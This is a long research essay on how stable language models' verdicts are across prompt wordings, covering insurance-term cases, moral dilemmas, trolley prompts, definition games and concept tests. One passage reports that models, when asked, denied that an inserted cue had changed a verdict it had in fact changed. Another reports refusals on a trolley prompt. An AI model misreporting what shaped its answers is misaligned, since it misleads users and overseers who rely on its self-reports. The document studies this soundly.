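Insurance disputes often depend on what a word covers. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, one question was whether "landscaping" covered installing an in-ground trampoline in a family's backyard. American judges often settle such questions by considering how an ordinary speaker would understand the word. In a 2024 opinion on the case, Judge Kevin Newsom reported asking language models, "What is the ordinary meaning of landscaping?" He reasoned that they could predict how ordinary people use words because they train on everything from novels to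 comment threads. In a later case he described them more cautiously, as a possible supplement to dictionaries.

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested this reasoning on 138 scenarios based on real insurance contracts. In one, Steve's policy covers accessories in or on his car, and an accident damages his satellite navigation device. The model has to say whether the policy covers the device, considering how ordinary speakers would understand "accessory". In an earlier study, 1,338 native English speakers in the United States had answered such questions with "yes", "no" or "can't decide", giving about 30 answers per scenario.

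The researchers asked 15 models about each scenario, wording the question in nine ways. Two versions asked whether the person was covered, one offering "yes or no" and the other "no or yes". A third asked whether he was *not* covered. Four asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, either that he was covered or that he was not. The last two offered lettered options, in opposite orders. The researchers took each verdict from the probabilities of the first token, so random variation between runs should have had little effect.

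The table gives the results by model. "Tuned" models have had further training in following instructions, while "base" models have mainly learned to continue text. The third column, calculated from the researchers' counts, gives the share of the nine forms of each scenario that produced the model's more common verdict, averaged over the scenarios. Choosing each verdict by coin toss would average 64%, and the lowest possible value is 56%. The last column gives R², the share of the variation in people's answers explained by a straight-line prediction from the model's probabilities. It uses the question form that worked best for each model.

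| Model | "Covered" verdicts on the plain yes-or-no question, out of 138 | Average agreement among the nine forms | Best R² with people's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77 | 82% | 0.60 |
| Llama 70B, tuned | 59 | 71% | 0.52 |
| Llama 70B, base | 28 | 67% | 0.25 |
| Llama 8B, tuned | 0 | 77% | 0.20 |
| Llama 8B, base | 80 | 67% | 0.04 |
| Llama 3B, tuned | 53 | 62% | 0.06 |
| Llama 3B, base | 127 | 59% | 0.03 |
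| Llama 1B, tuned | 138 | 56% | 0.01 |
| Llama 1B, base | 138 | 71% | 0.01 |
| Ministral 8B, tuned | 75 | 70% | 0.27 |
| OLMo 2 7B, tuned | 53 | 65% | 0.18 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base | 70 | 66% | 0.07 |
| Gemma 7B, tuned | 131 | 75% | 0.06 |
| Gemma 7B, base | 39 | 67% | 0.10 |
| GPT-2 medium | 5 | 63% | 0.01 |

In 84 of the 138 scenarios, most people said "covered". Six models each gave one verdict on at least 127 scenarios when asked the plain question, and three of those gave it on all 138. The tuned 1B Llama model would look perfectly steady if judged by that question alone.

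A program that always answered "yes", and always picked "A" when the options had letters, would give answers that count as "covered" on five of the nine forms and "not covered" on four, because some forms reverse what "yes" means. The tuned 1B model's answers split five to four on 129 of its 138 scenarios. We would expect this if the model's steadiness came from repeating an answer word rather than reaching a verdict about the policy.

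Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced the same verdict on all nine question forms, and five of those combinations were GPT-4's. GPT-4 gave its more common verdict on a scenario only 82% of the time on average, so a question form picked at random could not be expected to give the right verdict more often than that. Four forms produced 67% of the verdicts that differed from a model's majority verdict. Three of them asked about disagreement or contained a negation, and the fourth was one of the lettered lists. Even without those four, the verdicts were unanimous in only 33% of cases.

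Interpreting these results requires a human comparison, but none exists because the people in the earlier study answered only one form of the question. Purushothama and colleagues acknowledge that people also struggle with a question such as "Do you disagree that John is not covered?" A model that fails on it may have misread the question while still applying "landscaping" as before. Misreading is a less plausible explanation for the shifts between "yes or no" and "no or yes", though these were also among the rarest.

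GPT-4 came closest to people's answers. When the researchers chose the probability cut-off that best fit the human answers, it matched the human majority in 83% of scenarios, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". One of its clear errors concerned Belinda, who fills an upstairs bath with paint to dip her sculptures in. The bath cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of *water* from an internal source. GPT-4 gave "covered" a high probability, but only 17% of people chose it.

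Whether 83% agreement is good depends on the purpose. The legal scholar Eric Martínez used cases that courts had already decided and found that GPT-4 agreed with a clear majority of laypeople 83% of the time. He argued that models can track ordinary opinion at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues reply that judges should hesitate to rely on a system that is wrong so often and gives no reliable sign of when. The figure has a more basic weakness as evidence about a concept, because it comes from the one question form on which GPT-4 did best.

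Jonathan Choi's experiment, which the same paper describes, used fewer scenarios but many more wordings. Choi had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes, and found considerable sensitivity to wording across different models, training methods and ways of processing the output. Using so many wordings shows how verdicts on a single case are distributed. But the paraphrases sometimes changed the text substantially, including the disputed term, so some of the changed verdicts may have been correct answers to a different question. The nine fixed forms avoid that problem but cover far fewer wordings.

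### Scoring methods and newer models

Some of the reported instability may come from how researchers score answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that models' performance varied much less across wordings when another model judged the written answers. They blame much of the apparent sensitivity on methods that compare probabilities or require the answer to match a fixed string. This is a serious objection to studies that use first-token probabilities. But Purushothama and colleagues checked their first-token readings against answers they extracted by hand from the written output, and found the first-token method more robust. They had also ended their prompts with a cue such as "Final answer is:" so that the verdict would come first. The objection therefore has less force against their results, but it is a good reason to collect written answers as well.

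Their choice of models limits the results more. They mostly tested models with little training beyond text prediction, because Newsom's argument was about the amount of text models see. In a 2026 follow-up, Dawson Petersen and two members of the original team gave similar scenarios to GPT-5. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 was relatively robust to changes in the prompt, but its verdicts still did not correlate well enough with people's. *Speaking of Language* (2026) similarly reports that the leading commercial models are less sensitive to the form of the question than smaller ones and agree with people to some extent, but still give some implausible answers when they have to say yes or no.

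Current models also differ in how stable their answers are under rephrasing. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* rewrote legal problems from expert language into calm everyday language, and then into the language of someone in distress. Of the three frontier models it compared, one was almost completely robust to these changes, and the other two reacted in different ways. A stability score for one model is therefore weak evidence about another, even when both are recent.

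### Labels mistaken for moral preferences

Moral dilemmas provide further evidence about answer format. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) used the Moral Machine scenarios, in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the respondent chooses who will die. Kazuhiro Takemoto had earlier used such scenarios to infer which lives various models preferred to save.

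Oh and Demberg noticed that Takemoto's materials were unbalanced. The option labelled "Case 1" spared pets in 6,278 scenarios and humans in 2,039, while "Case 2" did the opposite, so a model that always chose "Case 1" would seem to value pets above people. Llama 2 7B mostly chose "Case 1" under the original wording. When the researchers replaced the labels with "(A)" and "(B)", it almost always chose "(B)" or gave no usable answer, and nearly all of its apparent preferences reversed.

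They then balanced the materials and gave each dilemma in 16 formats, combining two sets of labels with changes such as a new separator or a more personal question. Llama 2 7B gave the same answer in all 16 formats for 0% of dilemmas, Mistral 7B for 0.01%, Llama 3 8B for 1.28% and Llama 3.1 70B for 12.61%. These shares exaggerate the effect of format, because the models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.6. A model that gave its preferred answer in 95% of runs, whatever the format, would give the same answer in all 16 only 44% of the time. But that much random variation cannot explain a share as low as 12.61%, and some individual changes had large effects. For example, swapping the labels of the two cases changed 37% of the 70B model's answers.

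When one option killed people and the other spared them, the models were highly accurate across the prompts. So they could follow the instructions, and the labels could determine their answers only when values conflicted.

### The trolley problem, named and described

A model's refusal to answer can be mistaken for a verdict. In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave utilitarian answers more often than GPT-4o, endorsing the sacrifice of one person to save five. They told the model "You know the Trolley Problem" without describing any scenario, then asked "Should I pull the lever?" and required a yes or no.

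In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the test with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini and o3, and added three variations of the prompt. One reversed the order of "Yes or No", one described the scenario in full, and one asked whether it was morally permissible to pull the lever. GPT-4o answered yes in 14% of runs for both the original prompt and the reversed one, in 100% when the prompt described the scenario in full, and in 99% when it asked about permissibility.

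On the original prompt, 69% of GPT-4o's responses were refusals or gave no clear answer, so most of the jump from 14% to 100% was a change from no verdict to "yes", not from "no" to "yes". Himmelreich concludes that the request for advice triggered safety behaviour. But describing the scenario removed the effect even though the prompt still asked "Should I pull the lever?", so the request for advice cannot be the whole explanation. The refusals apparently came from combining that request with a famous case that the prompt named but did not describe.

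In the footbridge version, saving the five means pushing a man to his death. GPT-4o never answered yes, but GPT-4o-mini did so 92% of the time when asked about permissibility and at most 7% of the time on the other prompts. An act can be permissible without being what someone should do, so a respondent could consistently answer yes to one question and no to the other, although Himmelreich treats the prompts as different ways of eliciting one disposition. A simpler explanation for GPT-4o-mini's shift may be a bias towards the word "Yes", which it also gave on the trolley problem when the prompt swapped the meanings of "Yes" and "No".

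The same study found that verdicts can change with the date. GPT-4o answered yes to the original trolley prompt in 30% of runs on March 5, 2026, and in 14% nine days later, although the model version and settings were the same. A change in OpenAI's safety filters or servers is one possible cause. Because the rate was steady within each session, repeating the prompt many times in one session would not have revealed the change.

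### Who tells the story

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva separated kinds of rewording most clearly. They had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrite 2,939 disputes from the Reddit forum. Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one. Point-of-view edits retold the dispute in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon. Two people checked 100 of the rewritten disputes and agreed that all 100 kept the central conflict.

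The last column of the table shows how often three runs of an unaltered dispute failed to agree.

| Model | Verdicts changed by surface edits | Verdicts changed by point of view | Disagreement among identical runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 9.8% |

Surface edits changed 7.5% of verdicts across the four models, which the researchers regard as within the range of chance. This is fair for DeepSeek and Qwen, but GPT-4.1's rate is nearly twice the rate of disagreement among its identical runs, so some edits probably had an effect. One reason may be that some of the deleted sentences mattered.

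Changing the point of view altered 24.3% of verdicts, well above chance for every model. This need not be a mistake, because someone describing their own quarrel has an interest in how it sounds, and a careful reader may allow for that. If the models did the same, they were responding to a difference in evidence. But a user who only wants to know who was at fault could still get a different verdict by writing "he" instead of "I".

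Verdicts that nobody was at fault flipped 54% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that the other person was at fault. Verdicts were also more likely to flip after rewording if the model had contradicted itself on the same dispute in identical runs. Running an unaltered prompt several times is therefore an easy way to find the cases that need more testing.

Evidence is mixed on how much reasoning stabilizes verdicts. On the trolley problem, o3 and o3-mini endorsed pulling the lever in 86% to 100% of runs, whatever the prompt, and GPT-5 was steadier on the insurance cases when it reasoned. But when Van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed the order or placement of their instructions, four reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, changed 19.4% of their verdicts, about the same share as the models without reasoning. The forum disputes in that study may be harder to settle. The models'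 written reasoning contained more checking and reconsideration on the disputes where verdicts varied most.

Newer models still have this problem. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, tested GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B. They added short cues to dilemmas involving two groups, such as "I personally would prefer to save" followed by one of the groups. On three sets of questions, the cues shifted the models' choices by 12 to 18 percentage points on average, compared with 1 to 2.5 points when they repeated the prompts unchanged. Reasoning weakened the effect of emotional appeals and the user's preferences but strengthened the effect of example answers.

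Some cues had the opposite effect to the one intended. When the researchers followed up a sample of these cases, in 78% of them the model identified the cue but denied that it had made any difference. So asking a model whether the wording influenced its verdict is no substitute for changing the wording and checking whether the verdict changes.

### From "should I?" to "is it an X?"

Most of these experiments are about what someone should do or who deserves blame, whereas a test of a concept is about whether something is knowledge, water or landscaping. Answer format clearly affects tests of concepts too, since the insurance scenarios are about what a word covers and show the same problems with negation and lettered options.

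Models should refuse less often when asked whether Smith knows something, since no one is asking for advice about a death. They may refuse more often when asked about goal terms such as "harm" and "consent", which often appear in requests that models learn to refuse. Researchers should therefore count refusals separately, as Himmelreich did, instead of discarding them or recording them as "no".

Point of view should also matter less, because whether a belief counts as knowledge doesn't depend on how sympathetic the believer sounds. If the writer states in both versions that the described facts are true, the narrator's interests no longer justify a change in the verdict. Cues about the user's preferences are even easier to assess, since adding "I think Ruth knows the time" gives the story nothing that could make her know it.

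Language models' verdicts on borderline cases are probably fragile too. A verdict may flip because the model applies a definite concept unreliably, or because the concept does not settle the case. If the concept does not settle the case, the idealised verdict is "undecided", and a model that answers "yes" to one wording and "no" to another has not given that verdict. Including "undecided" among the options would help to distinguish unreliable application from an unsettled concept.

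### When the facts change

A model can fail to change its verdict when it should. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Sarah Schröder and colleagues changed a few words, and sometimes a single letter, in 30 short descriptions of behaviour. Their 374 participants rated either the original or the altered descriptions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). The researchers also gave both versions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur. The table gives average ratings for four of the descriptions.

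| Original and altered wording | People's ratings | GPT-4o-mini's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to "shame" him, or to "shave" him | −2.94, then 0.48 | −3.90, then −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release "wrongfully", or "rightfully", convicted prisoners | 2.60, then −1.35 | 3.86, then 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats, or rats | −2.78, then 1.24 | −3.96, then −1.59 |
| "Breaking", or "taking", a wounded fighter's hand to gain information | −2.30, then −1.16 | −3.94, then −2.59 |

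GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly changed with "shave" or "rightfully". The rats did change its rating, but not enough to cross the midpoint, so a yes-or-no question would have missed the change. Over all 30 descriptions, people's average ratings moved by 2.20 points, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama and 1.25 for Centaur. GPT-4o-mini's ratings had a correlation of 0.99 with people's on the original descriptions, but only 0.53 on the altered ones.

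GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the original and altered descriptions had a correlation of 0.99. The same correlation would have been evidence of stability if the alterations had been paraphrases, but they changed the meaning of the descriptions, so it showed a lack of sensitivity.

The prompt told the models that surprising words were not errors, so they probably did not take "shave" for a misprint of "shame". Schröder and colleagues suggest instead that models generalise to texts with similar tokens rather than similar meanings. This fits the results for the two models whose ratings shifted less, but the results for Llama and Centaur are less clear. The correlation between their ratings of the two versions was not significantly higher than people's after correction for multiple tests, although a separate comparison showed that they reacted differently from people. Some altered descriptions were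 very odd, such as closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito, and people disagreed more about them. None of the four models is recent, so the experiment is worth repeating with newer ones.

### Famous cases and newly written pairs

A model that has learned the textbook answer to a famous scenario, as it may have with Twin Earth, is more likely to miss a change in the facts. A well-known psychological task tests whether someone understands that another person can hold a false belief. In a typical version, a closed container has a misleading label, and the right answer is that a newcomer will expect to find what the label says. If the container is transparent, the right answer changes because the newcomer can see what is inside. Schröder and colleagues cite an experiment by Hu and others in which models ignored such changes and gave absurd answers, responding to the usual puzzle instead of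 the one in the prompt.

A model can look stable because it has learned the verdict on a particular case. Suppose a model's training data often states that Gettier's Smith lacks knowledge. The model may give that verdict under any wording that still mentions Smith, Jones and ten coins, so its flip rate on the story would be close to zero. The low rate would show that the model recognises the story, but its verdicts about other lucky beliefs could still be erratic. Pfeffer's trolley prompt is an extreme example because it names the case without stating any of the facts, so the model can rely only on what it has already learned.

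The remedy is to write new stories in pairs that differ in one relevant fact. For example:

*Ana reads the card on kennel 4. It records a rabies vaccination, so she concludes that the dog inside has had one. She is right. The card describes the dog that was there last week.*

In the second version, the last sentence is "The card describes the dog that is there now." The two versions differ by only a few words, Ana's belief is true in both, and neither mentions luck, coins or philosophers. In the second, she plainly has good evidence about the right dog. If "knowledge" excludes beliefs that are true by luck, she knows only in the second version. The researcher can then reword both versions, reverse the options and change an irrelevant fact, such as the kennel number.

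The same can be done with a famous story such as Smith's, by adding that he has also counted the coins in his own pocket and learned that he will get the job himself. He then has good evidence about the right man, and the published verdict no longer applies. The table shows the verdicts to expect from a model that applies a concept of knowledge that excludes luck, and from one that only repeats what philosophers said about Smith.

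| Story | Model that applies the concept | Model that recalls the published verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Smith's coins, original or reworded | Doesn't know | Doesn't know |
| Smith's coins, with good evidence about the right man | Knows | Doesn't know |
| Ana, with a card about last week's dog | Doesn't know | Could go either way |
| Ana, with a card about the present dog | Knows | Could go either way |

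The first row cannot distinguish the two models, however many times the researcher rewords it, but the other rows can. With enough stories, the researcher can test the difference numerically using the two rates defined earlier, s and f. A model that applies the concept should have about the same s and f on famous pairs as on new ones. If f is much lower for the famous pairs, some of the stability probably comes from recall. If s is also lower for them, the model is giving stock answers to altered cases.

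Twenty new pairs in four wordings make 160 prompts, or 1,600 answers at ten runs each, which is a small experiment for this field. People should judge the stories first, because many people attributed knowledge to Katie in the story of the swapped pen. If they attribute knowledge to Ana just as readily in the story of last week's vaccination card, a model that says she knows in both versions has not missed a difference that ordinary speakers notice. The stories should also stay unpublished until testing is over, since a later model could learn their verdicts too.

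## Whether a model's verdicts fit its own definitions

A researcher can also test a model's verdicts against its other answers, without a human answer key. Suppose a model defines a sandwich as a filling between two slices of bread, but also counts an open sandwich, which has only one slice, as a sandwich. If asked, it should then agree that the open sandwich is a counterexample to its definition.

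A case is a counterexample to a model's definition if the model applies the term to it but the definition doesn't cover it, or if the definition covers it but the model doesn't apply the term. The open sandwich is a counterexample of the first kind, because the model calls it a sandwich and the definition excludes it. A model that accepts the counterexample has given a poor definition, but its answers are consistent and a single concept could explain all its verdicts, whereas a model that rejects the counterexample has contradicted itself.

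### People also apply words they cannot define

A poor definition is weak evidence that someone lacks a concept. People who readily deny that Gettier's Smith has knowledge cannot define knowledge, or even much more ordinary words. Hampton reports in *How do people use and appraise concepts?* that people agree that a chair is a kind of furniture, yet many say that a child's car seat is a chair and not furniture. In another of his experiments, 54% of people agreed that a lift is a vehicle, while 80% of a similar group agreed that it is "a machine that is a vehicle". Every machine that is a vehicle is a vehicle, so the second figure should not be higher.

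Hampton's explanation is that people represent many concepts as a set of features with different weights. If fᵢ(x) is 1 when x has feature i and 0 when it doesn't, then x falls under the concept when

w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x) ≥ t,

where t is a threshold. The word "machine" gives more weight to features that lifts have, such as using energy to move things. A concept like this has a rule, but a dictionary definition would not capture it, and the rule shifts a little with the context.

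Hampton and Passanisi, in *When Intensions Do not Map Onto Extensions*, asked Sicilian students how typical items were of categories such as sport, and how important features were for membership. Each student's answers were fairly stable over a week, but two students who agreed about the typical sports were no more likely than others to agree about the important features. Typicality is an imperfect guide to verdicts, since people find bats moderately typical of birds and still deny that they are birds. Later work by Hampton and others used verdicts about membership, and found that the features a person listed predicted that person's verdicts better than they predicted someone else's. So people's definitions and verdicts are only loosely connected, and a model that used words just as people do would show some mismatch too.

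### Twenty concepts and 7,200 rounds of repair

In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models test and revise definitions, as philosophers do. They chose ten nouns and ten verbs, including "friend", "expert", "to lie" and "to consent", and Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple definition of each. A friend, for example, was "a person you like who also likes you". One copy of a model described a case that the definition would misclassify, another revised the definition to deal with it, and the cycle repeated.

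In 120 chains of 50 cycles, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random. In another 120 chains, each ten cycles long, Claude Opus 4.5 played both parts. The models saw all the earlier steps in half of the chains and only the current definition in the other half, but this made little difference.

The chain for "game" began with the definition "A game is an activity done for fun." The first counterexample was a stressed professional poker player who doesn't enjoy playing. Opus and all five human raters accepted it because poker is still a game, and Opus revised the definition. The next counterexample was children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Opus accepted this too, arguing that psychologists, game theorists and ordinary speakers count make-believe as a game. Four of the five raters rejected it because they did not think make-believe without rules is a game. The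 fifth found Opus's view plausible.

That disagreement was about c, the verdict on the case. Raters could also reject a counterexample because of d, what the definition covers. For example, one definition of "neighbor" required close proximity, and the proposed counterexample was a rural family whose nearest neighbor lives two miles away. Opus and all the raters rejected the counterexample because two miles can be close in the countryside.

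Drucker, Mahowald and three graduate students in philosophy judged 60 counterexamples from the early cycles of the Opus chains. They accepted 32% on average, whereas Opus accepted 60%. Individual raters disagreed with Opus 108 times, and in 96 of those cases Opus accepted the counterexample and the rater rejected it.

The table compares this disagreement with the disagreement among the raters. Cohen's κ measures agreement beyond chance as (p − e)/(1 − e), where p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each party says "valid". The averages come from the published figures for each pair.

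| Comparison | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Opus and the majority of the raters | 68% | 0.42 |
| Opus and one rater (average of five) | 64% | 0.33 |
| Two raters (average of ten pairs) | 68% | 0.27 |

The comparison in the first row favors Opus, because a majority vote removes some of the raters' individual quirks. In the second and third rows, which make a fairer comparison, Opus agreed with a philosopher about as well as two philosophers agreed with each other. But Opus had a strong tendency to accept cases, and the raters did not. Because of this difference, Opus and a rater would agree less often by chance than two raters would, so Opus's κ is higher than the raters' even though its raw agreement is lower.

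When Opus judged the counterexamples it had written in its own chains, it accepted only about 36% of them. This doesn't necessarily show a serious contradiction, because the task required a new counterexample at every step, even if Opus could no longer find a fault in the definition. Its acceptance rate fell from 69% for counterexamples to the starting definitions to between 17% and 30% from the sixth cycle on. This drop suggests that Opus found real faults in crude definitions and then ran out of faults to find.

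The definitions did not get much better as a result. Over 50 cycles in the mixed chains, they grew from 11 words to 95 on average. Opus rated them from 1 to 5, and its accuracy rating rose slightly in the first two cycles and then levelled off, while its conciseness rating fell from 4.9 to 1.7. Many of the words were added to answer counterexamples that Opus considered invalid. However, no human rated the definitions, so the finding that accuracy stopped improving depends on Opus, which was much more lenient than people about counterexamples. People also did not play the game under the same conditions, and they might have written long lists of exceptions by the fiftieth round too.

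Some definitions were steadier than others. In the Opus chains, nearly every definition of "to forgive" required giving up resentment. But the requirement that an expert understand principles, not just know a lot, appeared and disappeared about four times per chain. Opus evidently had no settled definition of "expert". Its verdicts on whether particular people were experts could still have been steady, but the experiment did not collect them.

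### Correct definitions, incorrect uses

A haiku has a more definite rule than a game, so errors are easier to identify. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models first defined each concept, and 94.2% of their definitions were correct. They then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly by classifying examples, writing new examples that met extra conditions, and editing examples so that they did or didn't fall under the concept.

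According to Mancoridis and colleagues, exams work for people because anyone who correctly answers certain small sets of questions about a concept will also sort all the other cases correctly. They call such a set a keystone. A model might answer the keystone questions correctly but sort other cases wrongly, which they call "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of Russian legend. In their experiment, they treated a correct definition as the keystone.

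The table shows how often the models failed. The figures for each subject are averages of the seven models' published rates. Guessing would produce 50% in the first column.

| Subject | Wrong classifications | Failed new examples | Failed edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |
| Overall | 28% | 40% | 40% |

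The published classification rates are twice as high, at 55% overall, because the researchers rescaled them so that guessing would score 100%. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the doubling makes the results look worse and makes them harder to interpret. This objection is fair for classification, but the post also halves the rates for the other two tasks, which the researchers had not doubled. The post still treats the results as some evidence that models generalise badly.

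The post's other objections matter more. The experiment had no human participants, and students often memorise a definition without being able to use it, so a correct definition may not be a keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated this by checking what happened when a model also had to classify some examples correctly to pass the keystone. Its later performance improved only modestly. This shows that the models' failures were not confined to concepts they had merely memorised, though it doesn't show how people would have done.

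The post also questions the examples of psychological biases, which came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Experts labelled each example by majority vote, but whether an anxious message shows "catastrophizing" is debatable, so some of the 35% may reflect doubtful labels.

In game theory, the main difficulty was probably calculation. Models had to construct payoff tables that met several numerical conditions at once, and a program checked the results. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed for every concept, yet it classified 82% of the game theory examples correctly. A slip in constructing a zero-sum game does not show that someone who can recognise one lacks the concept.

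### When a model rejects its own examples

Mancoridis and colleagues considered two explanations of the failures: a model might have a consistent but slightly wrong concept, or it might have conflicting ideas of the same concept. To test this, they asked nine models to write examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked each model in separate queries whether the ones it had written fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 31%, compared with roughly 7% for DeepSeek-V3 and 2% for the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. (These figures are again half the published scores, which the paper doubles.) The researchers concluded that the models have conflicting ideas of the same concept.

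A third explanation fits the numbers equally well. Suppose that a model has one correct rule but makes a mistake in 20% of the examples it writes and, independently, in 20% of its classifications. It will contradict itself whenever it makes exactly one of the two mistakes, which happens with probability

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32.

That rate is for GPT-4o. One of the paper's examples looks like a mistake of this sort. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't rhyme. Its classification agreed with its definition, and the only error was in completing the poem.

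A model that makes the same mistake when writing examples and when classifying them will never contradict itself, so a low rate of self-contradiction does not prove that a model has the right concept. DeepSeek-R1 almost always accepted its own examples, yet 39% of the examples it wrote in the main experiment failed. The two results are not strictly comparable, because examples in the main experiment also had to meet added conditions, such as including a particular word.

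Nobody appears to have repeated the whole benchmark with current models, but a related experiment on technical vocabulary suggests that the problem persists. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested models on deliberately falsified definitions. All the models missed the fault in 69 of them. In 78 other cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one model without reasoning rejected. Sometimes a model mentioned the fault in its written reasoning but still accepted the definition. The paper suggests that the model's confidence in a familiar definition outweighed its analysis.

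### Can a dentist breathe?

Verdicts about a class should also fit verdicts about its members. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) gives the example of a model that rates it plausible for a person to breathe but not for a dentist to do so. The experiment used RoBERTa, a 2019 model, with extra training to distinguish plausible events from implausible ones. In one actual result, it rated a chef knitting clothing very plausible and a worker knitting a shirt implausible.

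Porada used WordNet, a database that arranges concepts from specific to general, to measure the problem. As one moves from "penguin flies" to "bird flies" to "animal flies", plausibility should rise to the most suitable level and then fall. Few scores should therefore be higher than both their neighbours or lower than both. About half of RoBERTa's scores were, compared with the two thirds expected from random numbers, so the hierarchy had only a modest influence on them.

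Adding WordNet's categories to the model's input hardly helped. Taking the highest score the model gave to an event or any more general version of it helped more. This ensured, for example, that "a dentist breathes" scored at least as high as "a person breathes". On one set of human judgments, the chance that a plausible event outscored an implausible one rose from 67% to 74%. Imposing consistency on the model's scores brought them closer to people's judgments, which suggests that some of the inconsistency was error.

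The experiment first appeared in 2021, and Porada notes that larger models such as GPT-3.5 have since done much better on the same data. Plausibility also differs from category membership and does not always carry over between levels of a hierarchy, since a baby might fit in a shoebox but a person in general would not. Hampton's participants also departed from the hierarchy when they said that car seats were not furniture. But car seats are unusual chairs, and there is no similar reason to doubt that dentists breathe.

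### One rule with errors, or no single rule

These mismatches may arise because a model applies one rule but makes mistakes, or because its answers come from several processes that together don't follow a single rule. If the model applies one rule, a researcher can repeat questions to remove errors and then predict verdicts on new cases. Otherwise, a high agreement score on one kind of question gives little reason to expect the model's verdicts to agree with a primary intension on other kinds.

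Some rule fits any finite list of answers, as Kripke's example of addition showed. "One rule" therefore has to mean a rule simple enough to predict answers the researcher has not yet collected. It could be a weighted sum like Hampton's rather than the definition the model gives. The table lists patterns that would favour each explanation.

| What the researcher does | One rule, applied with errors | No single rule |
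|---|---|---|
| Repeats each question many times | Mistakes scatter, and the majority answers agree across tasks | Majority answers are firm within a task but conflict between tasks |
| Makes the task easier without changing the case | Mismatches become rare | Mismatches remain in easy cases |
| Points out a mismatch, varying which answer came first | The model settles on the same answer each time | The answer it keeps depends on the order or wording |
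| Predicts new verdicts from old ones | One simple rule works for every task | Each task needs its own rule |

The first test would work well on random mistakes. If a model misclassifies an example 20% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of five answers will be wrong only about 6% of the time. Taking the majority answer would not correct a systematic mistake, so researchers need the other tests as well.

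For concepts with a definite rule, the evidence leans towards models applying a single rule but making errors. Gemini failed most when the task required calculation, and the reasoning models contradicted themselves much less than GPT-4o did. The results for software definitions are harder to explain this way, because the models that wrote out their reasoning sometimes did worse, and they gave verdicts that didn't reflect a fault they had already found. That looks more like two processes, one that recognises a familiar definition and one that analyses it.

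Opus's acceptance of so many counterexamples is even harder to classify. Random mistakes would not produce a split of 96 to 12. Opus may be consistently following a different rule, applying words such as "game" more broadly than the raters did. It may also tend to accept a case because the prompt presents it as a counterexample. A researcher could separate these possibilities by asking in a new session, with no definition in the prompt, whether make-believe without rules is a game. If Opus answered yes, its acceptance of the counterexample would fit its own verdict, but if it answered no, it probably accepted the case because the prompt called it a counterexample.

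Another check is to put a definition in the prompt and see whether the verdicts follow it. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) reports that models differ in how much their classifications change when researchers supply incorrect definitions. If a model's verdicts stayed the same when its own definition of "expert" was added to the prompt, that would suggest either that the definition already described how it applied the word or that it was ignoring the definition. Testing a deliberately altered definition as well would show which, because a model that ignores definitions would keep the same verdicts there too.

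## Whose concept a model's verdict expresses

A single rule could predict all of a model's verdicts about experts without being the model's own rule. Language models learn from millions of people who use words differently, and they can imitate many of those people on request, so it is unclear whose primary intension their verdicts would approximate.

### Four candidates

Shops and recipes treat tomatoes as vegetables, and most people wouldn't put them in a fruit salad. Yet many of those people will say, if asked, that a tomato is technically a fruit. If a model also says so, its verdict may reveal any of four things.

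| What the verdict may reveal | Evidence that would support this |
|---|---|
| The model's own concept | One rule predicts its verdicts in new stories, whatever character the prompt assigns, even where the rule departs from common usage and from textbooks |
| The usage of the people who wrote the training text | The verdicts follow how writers apply the word in passing, as in recipes, and differ in a model that learned from writers with other habits |
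| What people say about usage | The verdicts follow textbooks and dictionaries where ordinary practice differs, and become erratic in cases that textbooks don't discuss |
| The concept of a character the model is playing | The verdicts change with the character and match what such people say |

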